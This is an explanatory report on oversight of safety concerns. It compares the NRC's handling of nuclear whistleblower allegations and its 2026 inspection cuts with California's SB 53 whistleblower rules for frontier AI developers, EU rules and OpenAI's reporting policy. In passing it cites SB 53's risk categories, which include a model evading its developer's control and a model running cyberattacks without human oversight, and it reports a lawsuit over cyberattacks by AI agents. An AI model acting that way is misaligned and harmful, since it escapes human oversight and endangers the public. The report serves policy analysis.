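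Staff at Davis-Besse raised issues and the company left many of them uncorrected, so a high number of internal reports does not by itself show that a company fixes its problems. The corporate study also combined reports about harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety, and it measured outcomes by lawsuits and settlements. A company could do well on those measures by resolving personnel disputes early and still ignore an engineer who reports a leak.

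## Why did the NRC not make these measures formal performance indicators?

A *performance indicator* is a measure with fixed thresholds, and the NRC inspects a plant more closely once the plant crosses one. The agency has indicators for unplanned reactor shutdowns and other technical matters, but none for allegations or for whether staff feel free to speak up. The median rule also has a threshold, but exceeding it doesn't change a site's rating.

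### The 1997 proposal

In February 1997, while all three Millstone reactors were shut, the NRC asked for comments on a standard way to spot and correct a poor climate for raising concerns. Its 1996 policy statement had set out what it expected of companies. The new plan added warning signs and remedies, with draft wording that could go into a regulation, a policy statement or the agency's enforcement policy. The NRC's executive director for operations later reported on the plan to the Commission. According to Callan (1997), in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*, the NRC had proposed five signs that a workplace might be getting worse:

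1. The Labor Department or NRC investigators find that a company discriminated against employees for raising concerns.
2. Either of them finds a hostile work environment.
3. Complaints to the NRC about harassment and intimidation rise significantly or stay high.
4. Technical allegations rise significantly or stay high, particularly if employees make little use of the company's own channels or use them less than before.
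5. Other evidence shows that those channels don't work, such as breaches of confidentiality or a lack of feedback to people who raise concerns.

Official findings of discrimination arrive late, as they did at Millstone. The sign that combines technical allegations with use of internal channels is more promising because it resembles the external share. Of the three invented sites in the first section, it would identify site B, whose staff take many of their concerns outside. It would probably miss site C, where frightened staff report little to anyone. Only the broad item about failing channels might have covered such a workplace, if inspectors had found the evidence.

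The NRC also proposed four remedies. It could require a company to set up an employee concerns program, order an independent survey of staff with follow-ups, order an independent group to oversee the workplace, or impose a *holding period*.

Under a holding period, the electrician who lost his job after complaining to his foreman would have kept his pay and benefits while the company investigated, reconsidered the facts and negotiated with him. After telling him its final decision, the company would have paid him for two more weeks so that he could file a complaint with the Labor Department. If he filed one, the payments would have continued until the department investigated and made a finding. The NRC also asked about a broader plan that would require every licensee, whatever its record, to adopt holding periods and survey its staff periodically.

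### Thirty-one comments

The NRC received 31 comments, 24 of them from the nuclear industry, including 18 from reactor operators and two from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The other seven came from four individuals or small contractors, the state of Illinois, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a union local. Most commenters backed NEI, and almost all thought the NRC already had the powers it needed.

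NEI made four arguments:

- The NRC's existing methods already made companies pay attention to the climate for raising concerns.
- The plan was an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy" and might harm safety.
- The NRC would have to make subjective judgements to apply the warning signs.
- The remedies, especially a compulsory holding period, were inappropriate and probably wouldn't survive a legal challenge.

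The claim about harm to safety was that a mistaken judgement by the NRC could damage morale and convince workers that managers treated concerns unfairly, undermining a company's efforts to build trust. That could happen, but a mistaken chilling effect letter could do the same harm, and the NRC could already send those. NEI's worry about the holding period was more specific to the plan. If employees keep full pay while a complaint is open, some will have a reason to file baseless complaints or refuse early settlements.

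The Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the plan, although it usually wanted the NRC to be tougher on the industry. It thought the 1996 policy would be enough if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently, and it took no position on the holding period. It pointed out that the NRC had barred a senior manager from licensed work for five years for his part in intimidating an employee, but had announced this only in a press release. Companies train their staff on the NRC's *information notices*, not its press releases, so few managers would have learned from the case. Callan's staff agreed to use the notices more.

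Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the plan because the union thought the existing regulations were inadequate. Another commenter, Cheney & Associates, expected little from the plan. The firm thought similar strategies had failed because neither the government nor the companies had respected them.

### What the staff dropped and what they kept

In November 1997 Callan recommended that the Commission withdraw the plan. The staff agreed that they needed to decide each case on its own facts, and that they could already issue orders and fines, demand information and send chilling effect letters. They dropped the compulsory holding period because of legal questions and the potential for abuse, but still encouraged companies to use one voluntarily. They also drafted a law that would reinstate workers as soon as the Labor Department's investigators found discrimination.

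Callan wrote that many commenters had mistaken the warning signs for fixed indicators, which the staff had never intended them to be. He wrote that there were "no singular indicators" of decline. Any one piece of data could be interpreted in more than one way, but all the evidence together might show that a workplace was getting worse.

This didn't answer NEI's objection. If the NRC set a fixed threshold, it would treat an ambiguous number as proof, but if it weighed all the evidence, it would make the kind of judgement that NEI called subjective. The staff chose to use judgement, but without a formal system that tied it to set consequences.

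Callan also noted that the NRC could take enforcement action only over the results of a poor climate, such as discrimination or a failure to identify faults. That explains why the agency couldn't fine a company over a warning sign, but it's a weaker reason not to have an indicator. The NRC later made unplanned shutdowns an indicator, though they aren't necessarily violations either.

The staff still wanted to spot trends before someone alleged discrimination or the climate failed, because once fear is widespread, a company struggles to get its employees to help find and fix the causes. Noticing a decline early would also take the NRC less work than dealing with another case like Millstone. The staff therefore planned to put the warning signs into the allegation directive and the enforcement manual, with an emphasis on judgement, and to consider them in the meetings where managers assessed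 each plant. The agency's research office was also studying whether a survey could detect a deteriorating climate.

A fixed threshold would have had another drawback, which Callan didn't raise. If a high number of allegations automatically brought more inspectors, managers would have had a reason to discourage staff from calling the NRC. The count would then have fallen, and the workplace would have appeared to improve.

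### Fixed thresholds from 2000

The NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. Its predecessor, the *systematic assessment of licensee performance*, had a reputation for being inconsistent, opaque and "highly subjective", according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's current executive director for operations. The agency wanted a system that would rate two plants with the same problems in the same way.

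The NRC divided its priorities into seven *cornerstones*. Four concern reactor safety: preventing events that could lead to an accident, keeping safety systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover the radiation exposure of workers and the public, and the last covers protection against sabotage and intruders.

Plants report data for performance indicators in these areas, and inspectors add their findings. NRC staff rate each result green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness. Results worse than green generally go into a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how closely the agency oversees the plant. When King's staff reviewed 25 years of results, they chose unplanned shutdowns as one measure because the data are objective and rarely open to interpretation. Allegation counts are less objective and more open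 to interpretation.

None of the seven cornerstones covers whether people speak up, and the climate for raising concerns has no performance indicator. This is probably partly because the climate fits badly into a system that the NRC built to remove subjective judgement. Inspectors still examined the climate when they checked how a company found and fixed its problems, and in March 2001 the NRC expanded its guidance on how to do this.

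The NRC now learns little about most plants from the indicators it did adopt, because so few results are worse than green that the indicators rarely distinguish one plant from another. The average number of such results each year was 86 percent lower in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014. King attributes this to better performance, which fits the fall in other measures such as shutdowns. In 2025, staff planned the first comprehensive review of the indicators since 2006, to cover each cornerstone better. They soon dropped the review after the industry said staff already had access to the data they needed. One commissioner called this a "missed opportunity" (Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

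In January 2026 the NRC agreed to stop entering white findings in the Action Matrix if the company had identified the problem itself. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the aim is to encourage companies to look for such problems. A performance indicator based on allegations would discourage them from looking, because each report from a worker would count against the company.

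### Safety culture comes in through inspections

After the discovery at Davis-Besse in 2002, the NRC changed its inspections instead of adding an indicator. In September 2003, it told inspectors to look harder at problems that plants had long left unresolved. In August 2004, the Commission gave its staff instructions on safety culture, and the resulting changes reached the main inspection procedure in June 2006. Since then, inspectors have looked at companies' assessments of their own safety culture and watched for places where employees may be reluctant to report problems.

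Inspectors also consider whether a finding was caused by a *cross-cutting aspect*, a habit or weakness that can affect any part of a plant. Three of these concern the freedom to speak: the company's policy against retaliation, its alternative channels for concerns, and the free flow of information. If findings with related causes accumulate, the NRC can name a cross-cutting issue in its assessment letter to the plant. The method is indirect because inspectors need a finding before they can identify its cause. A plant where people are afraid to speak but nothing has yet gone wrong with the equipment may have no findings to classify.

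The 2011 policy statement on safety culture didn't give companies a new legal duty or the NRC a new indicator.

The NRC's current inspection procedure still includes several of the 1997 warning signs as examples to help inspectors judge the climate at a plant.

| Warning sign proposed in 1997 | Closest match in the 2026 procedure |
|---|---|
| Official findings of discrimination | A serious enforcement action, or a confirmatory order, that involves discrimination |
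| A finding of a hostile work environment | A chilling effect letter that the plant received during the period or that remains open |
| Rising or persistently high harassment complaints | Total allegations at least double the industry average after a jump, or over triple for two years |
| Rising technical allegations while staff use internal channels less | The same allegation figures, with no comparison with internal reports |
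| Other evidence that internal channels fail | Several people in a work group who won't raise concerns, or an assessment that identifies a troubled group |

The numbers make the signs about allegations more precise than they were in 1997, but the signs no longer include a comparison with internal reports. Inspectors who review a company's employee concerns records can still make that comparison. The numbers are examples, and crossing one doesn't change a plant's position in the Action Matrix.

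### The 2026 revision

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to identify improvements to its inspection programs. A May 2025 executive order from President Trump then directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. King's staff responded in February 2026 with the plan to cut annual baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant gets, from 2,018 hours per site to 1,245. The Commission approved most of it on 25 March.

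The 38 percent reduction includes savings from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections as well as the effect of that vote, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commissioners also changed the staff's plan by requiring a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, which saves about 117 more hours a year. They also restored a team inspection that the staff wanted to drop, which adds back about 35 hours a year, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy. If the staff's other estimates hold, the new total is about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 percent. Crowell noted that hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so the program is now about half its largest size.

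King argues for the cuts by saying that plants have improved. Events that could have been precursors to an accident have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. These are good reasons to think that equipment is failing less often, but they don't show whether employees have become more or less willing to speak up since 2000. King also acknowledges that fewer hours could delay discovering the early causes of a decline.

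The Commission also set stricter criteria for recording a finding. For example, a fault that might make a plant less stable in future will now count as minor, and inspectors will generally record a finding only if the fault had some actual effect. Companies still have to fix minor problems, but King expects fewer green findings and notes that this may affect how the NRC identifies cross-cutting issues. Inspectors will have fewer findings to trace to causes such as a poor flow of information.

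### What happens to the interviews

Until this year, the team inspection held at each plant every two years used four inspectors, who reviewed the corrective action program, the use of lessons from other plants, the company's self-audits, and whether anything was stopping people from speaking freely. To assess the last of these, they interviewed staff even at plants about which the NRC had received few allegations.

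King's staff proposed to end this regular inspection and have resident inspectors cover its subjects. These inspectors would have monitored the climate through their daily work or a more detailed annual check. A regional manager could have ordered a special inspection if their monitoring or allegations suggested a problem.

The staff relied mainly on a review of ten years of findings. Inspectors had made 972 findings under this procedure, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team inspections. King doesn't say how many of the 972 came from the teams. If one in ten did, and those were as likely as the others to be white, there would still be a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) that none of the 12 white findings came from the teams.

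Findings are also a poor way to judge interviews about the climate, because fear of speaking up isn't in itself a violation that inspectors can record. Crowell made the related objection that the count of white findings "misrepresents the purpose" of the inspection, which is to check, before a serious problem gets through, that a company's system for catching problems works.

At least four of the five commissioners wanted to keep the team inspection. Wright argued in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that outsiders bring a fresh perspective that resident inspectors can't. Marzano (2026) warned in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that without the team inspection the NRC would be less able to detect early signs of a declining safety culture.

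The commissioners chose a version of the inspection that doesn't include the interviews. In *Staff Requirements*, the memo that records the decision, Herrera (2026) told staff to keep the inspection but hold it every three years, with two fewer people, and to limit it to corrective action programs. Marzano had asked for that limit, although it removes the part of the inspection most relevant to his warning. Crowell thought resident inspectors might be able to review the workplace climate.

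The NRC staff's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision* listed an alternative that would have kept the interviews. A full team would have inspected every four years, and a smaller team halfway between would have examined both the corrective action program and the climate for raising concerns. The smaller inspection would have used hours already set aside for annual checks, so it wouldn't have needed extra time.

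Since May 2026, the climate has been one of the subjects inspectors may choose to examine each year, and none of their required tasks includes interviewing staff about it. They have 90 to 110 hours for all the subjects they examine, or about 12 hours each. At Quad Cities in 2024, inspectors heard from 179 people. Even in hour-long sessions with ten people at a time, meeting that many would take 18 hours, not including any writing.

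Inspectors can still hold interviews when something worries them, but they will now depend more on other evidence, such as allegation counts and companies' own surveys, to decide where to hold them. A site like Saint Lucie would still attract attention, but site C might not. Under the old schedule, inspectors would have interviewed people at site C within two years even if nobody had called the NRC.

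The NRC plans to assess the effects of the changes by December 2028. Marzano had also asked for a second assessment in December 2029, once every plant has had its first three-yearly inspection, but the Commission's instructions don't include that date. Quad Cities could go without another round of interviews until the first assessment, four years after those 179 people spoke to inspectors.

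## What will SB 53 and similar laws put on record?

The NRC considered giving allegation counts a formal role in its ratings but decided to rely on judgement instead. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must report every year from 2027 on what staff at AI developers have disclosed. Nobody knows yet how many disclosures to expect or what a rise or fall would mean.

The duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Its whistleblower rules are in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025).

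The rules apply to *frontier developers*, which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some apply only to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Who can report what

Suppose three people are worried about how a large developer tested a new model.

A product engineer might learn that her company released a model without running a test it had promised in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so she would have reason to think the company broke the law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, or to someone in the company with the authority to investigate or correct it. The employee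 needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, and is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

A safety researcher may know that the company ran the test but think it is too weak to catch dangerous behaviour. If the weak test doesn't violate anything, the general statute doesn't help him. SB 53 helps him only if he is a *covered employee*, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

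A contractor the company hired to look for weaknesses in the model may notice both problems, but neither law protects her because both cover only employees. The nuclear retaliation rules, by contrast, would protect the contract electrician who complained about cables.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

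- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The researcher can take his concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above him, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate it. He can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The company can't use a contract to stop him.

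If a company punishes a covered employee who made a report and the employee sues, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This requirement helps the employee considerably because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment while the case proceeds must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

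### What the company will know

Each large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting these dangers or any violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. The NRC aims to update allegers at least every 180 days. Because reports can be anonymous, the company needs a system that lets it send updates to people without knowing who they are.

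At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

These duties should leave a company with a count of internal reports and a monthly history of each one, including how long it has been open. The history may be more useful, since a count would not have shown the long delays at Davis-Besse. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to add up its internal reports or give the state any figures about them.

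A company could also learn how many covered employees it has. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. Only the second option requires a list of recipients, which the company could use to calculate the number of reports per hundred covered employees.

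The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes some weaknesses in the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use it but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If a company identifies and punishes someone who reported an honest hunch, that person might have no claim under SB 53's own protections. The law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify reporters, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel. It also doesn't define what makes the reporting process "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers could run it.

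The quarterly briefings seem likely to give boards a less accurate overview of employees' concerns than the Institute expects, because boards will see only the concerns that staff were willing to report through the channel. If staff at a company were frightened, as they were at site C, its board would receive a short and reassuring list.

### What the Attorney General will count

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees. It must cover the employee reports that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous annual report. SB 53 sets no deadline within the year, so the first annual report could come out some time after 1 January.

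The Attorney General's report would count at most one of the three people in the example. The researcher would count if he went to the Attorney General and someone there reviewed his report, but not if he used the company's channel or went to a federal agency. The engineer's report of a broken promise might be the easiest to prove, but the Attorney General doesn't have to include it unless her job makes her a covered employee. The contractor isn't an employee and wouldn't count.

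It's also unclear what counts as reviewed. The Attorney General has to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the total includes calls handled by another agency.

The NRC publishes its allegation counts by site, so anyone can see when a plant like Saint Lucie stands out. But California's summaries won't reveal which developer a report concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

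The industry-wide total will probably be small, and small totals vary a lot by chance. If covered employees sent the Attorney General an average of two reports a year, independently of each other, the Poisson formula gives no reports in 14 percent of years and five or more in 5 percent. Publicity about the hotline could also raise the total from zero in the first year to five in the second, though a reader would probably suspect that something had gone wrong at the companies.

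| What SB 53 requires | What someone could count | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Internal reports | The company, with a briefing for officers and directors every quarter |
| Monthly updates | Age and status of each report | The company, and the reporter for their own case |
| Notice of rights, if sent individually | Covered employees | The company |
| Annual report on disclosures | Covered employees' reports that the Attorney General reviewed | The Attorney General; the Legislature and governor see aggregated information |
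| Incident reporting by all frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the Legislature and governor see aggregated information |
| Summaries of risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Assessments submitted | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

Neither the Attorney General nor the developer would have both numbers needed to calculate the external share, the proportion of all reports that go outside the company. The Attorney General will know how many covered employees contacted the state about each developer, if the employees named it. The developer will know how many used its own channel. SB 53 doesn't require either to share its count with the other.

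Outsiders can't fill the gap with public records requests. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the state, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A company's records of its internal reporting channel aren't public records. The new exemption doesn't cover the engineer's report, although other exemptions might.

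The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may still share individual reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

### What the record will miss

Contractors are the most obvious gap. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so they may see problems before employees do. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to speak up before knowing whether the court would agree. If the NRC had left contractors out of its 2024 count for Saint Lucie, it would still have noticed the plant but known less about what happened during outages.

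The Institute for Law & AI also finds it unclear which employees are covered. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if someone is hurt or property is lost as a result. On a broad reading, anyone who works on information security is covered. On a narrow reading, only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks might be, and courts may have to decide. Until they do, the same number of reports could give very different reporting rates. If 10 people at a company report, the rate is 20 percent if 50 employees are covered and 1 percent if 1,000 are.

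The narrow definition of catastrophic risk is also a problem. It excludes a risk of 49 deaths, a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents, and any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, whatever its scale. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to a single person. The Institute worries that employees who can't estimate the harm will stay quiet. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough, which reduces the problem but may not reassure someone deciding whether to risk a career.

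The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, since the company may have to pay damages and legal fees.

The last gap is the lack of clear authority to act on a report. If the researcher convinces the Attorney General that a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, the Institute sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The researcher's report might therefore do nothing more than add one to an annual total. The NRC, by contrast, could demand a sworn answer from the University of Missouri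 without finding a violation.

Some disclosures would fare better. The engineer's report alleges a violation, for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also shown that he will take developers to court. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). But he sued after the attacks had happened, and the protection for catastrophic risks is meant for reports made before any harm occurs.

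### The case for a narrower law

Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors. The Assembly committee's staff list the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but give no separate reason for it. They note that this leaves outside testers and auditors without protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had also weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

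The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the fullest argument against special rules for AI. They wrote that the state's existing laws deliberately protect reports of illegal acts, so that everyone knows which reports are covered. They argued that people in research and development can disagree sharply about what counts as a risk, and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are "inherently subjective". They also thought a separate standard for one industry would cause confusion.

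The business groups are right that the wording leaves room for disagreement, and the nuclear industry said much the same about the NRC's warning signs in 1997. But a law that protects only reports of illegal acts is of little use when the worrying activity is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained about this in 2024. The other laws the groups cited wouldn't fill the gap, because one protects people who report unsafe working conditions and the other, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is mainly about fraud at public companies.

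Limiting the protection to covered employees has a better justification. People whose job is to assess these risks are likely to make better-informed reports, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. An agency with little technical expertise might learn more from five reports by specialists than from a hundred by people who had heard rumours. But many contractors are specialists too, so this doesn't justify leaving them out.

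There is also a political argument for a narrower law. SB 1047 was broader and had whistleblower protections, but it produced no record because Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 passed with the support of Anthropic, one of the developers it was written for. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed.

Newsom may now favour a wider law. In November 2026, an expert panel he had convened recommended protecting contractors and former employees. It also recommended that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

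### Which companies count as large

As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. More companies have probably qualified since then. Operations from later fine-tuning and other material changes count toward the 10^26 threshold, as do those from the original training, and the revenue test moves to a new calendar year each January. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so whether they count as large frontier developers depends only on computing power. In a 2025 letter to legislators, Anthropic described itself as one of the frontier developers the bill would govern.

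Outsiders can't easily check which developers SB 53 covers, because the transparency report that developers must publish with each new model doesn't have to include how much computing power they used. The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any changes to the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether others can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among California's open choices.

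The Attorney General's report is harder to keep anonymous when there are few companies. If only two frontier developers exist and one knows that none of its staff went to the state, it can attribute every employee report to its competitor. If both have small safety teams, managers may be able to guess who spoke. The NRC withholds counts for most small materials licensees for this reason. The Attorney General may also have to withhold counts, and could satisfy the confidentiality rule in the first few years by publishing very little.

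### The EU's rules and its mention of surveys

Other states have followed California. Singer and colleagues mention similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill that New York legislators had passed by September 2025 protected contractors. The EU's system is older.

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and the family members of the person who reports. SB 53 does not cover family members, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

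The EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report violations of the act. Like California's general statute, the directive concerns violations, so it doesn't cover every danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The safety researcher with a weak test could argue that the company was failing to do so, which would make his concern a suspected violation. The act's default threshold for this group of models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

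Under the EU directive, employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Member states also send the European Commission annual statistics, where they have them centrally, on how many reports their authorities received, how many investigations followed and how those ended, which California's report doesn't have to cover. But the EU totals combine reports on everything from food safety to public procurement, so those about AI could be hard to pick out.

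The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. One example it gives of an indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about serious risks, aware of the channels for doing so and familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use internal channels and the company acts on their reports.

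This comes closer to the NRC's 2005 guidance than anything in SB 53. The code treats active use of internal channels as a good sign, which fits Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits. But the code mentions surveys only as an example and sets no minimum score, frequency or response rate. A company can also choose the questions, and INPO's survey showed how easily people give nearly perfect scores to flattering questions.

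### Has Congress overridden SB 53?

The US has no federal equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower rules. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

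Grassley's bill would protect current employees, former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. All three people in the example could probably report something under it. However, it is an employment protection bill, and The Legal 500 describes nothing in it that would require a company or agency to count the reports.

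Federal law can override SB 53, but none had done so by early December 2026. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about when federal rules override state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that Congress still hadn't passed comprehensive AI legislation.

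Proposals in Congress could change this. In June two House members released a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws.

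The House members introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting state laws more protective than the bill survive, but she hadn't released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

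Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, and SB 53 may not count as new because it is already in force. But if Congress did override California's transparency rules, the whistleblower protections would cover much less. The product engineer can report the missing test as a violation only because SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. Without that requirement, the company would have broken its promise but probably not the law.

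## What is known about staff raising concerns at AI developers?

California's first annual report will cover only what staff tell the Attorney General. For now, outsiders have four kinds of evidence about whether people at AI developers raise safety concerns: open letters, resignations, complaints to authorities, and what companies disclose about internal reports. Internal reports and complaints would be the closest match for the NRC's allegation counts, but companies and authorities keep nearly all of them confidential. Letters and resignations are easy to see, but they show only that some people were willing to speak, not how many others had a concern and kept quiet.

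### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement* agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After this became public, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

Former employees are often the easiest people for a regulator to hear from, because they no longer have a job to lose. If they have signed away the right to criticise the company, an outsider can't tell whether they are silent because they are content or because they have to be.

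On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI staff. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they wanted AI companies to commit to four things:

- not enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not retaliating for such criticism;
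- setting up a verifiable, anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- encouraging open criticism, and letting staff voice concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliating against people who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline". The hotline had opened only that April (OpenAI, 2026), so staff had had about two months to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI's own staff also handled the reports, so the hotline wasn't the independent route the signatories wanted.

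In July 2024, insiders also raised concerns that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such disclosures and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. If employees believed they needed permission, a lack of earlier complaints to regulators wouldn't show that they had few concerns.

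### What staff can do now

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. Under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), anyone who works for the company, including contractors, can use the hotline, and the Compliance team can reply to an anonymous reporter without learning who they are. Staff can also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy links to the California Attorney General's whistleblower page.

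OpenAI treats misconduct differently from what it calls *AI safety concerns*. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, such as those about harassment.

When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

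The three worried people from the previous section would get different treatment under this policy. The product engineer could report her company's skipping of a promised test as an intentional breach of company policy, which counts as misconduct. But OpenAI also lists failure to follow its safety framework as an AI safety concern, so she might get the slower route. The safety researcher who thinks the test is too weak would certainly get the slower route. The contractor could also use the hotline, although OpenAI wants contractors to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency.

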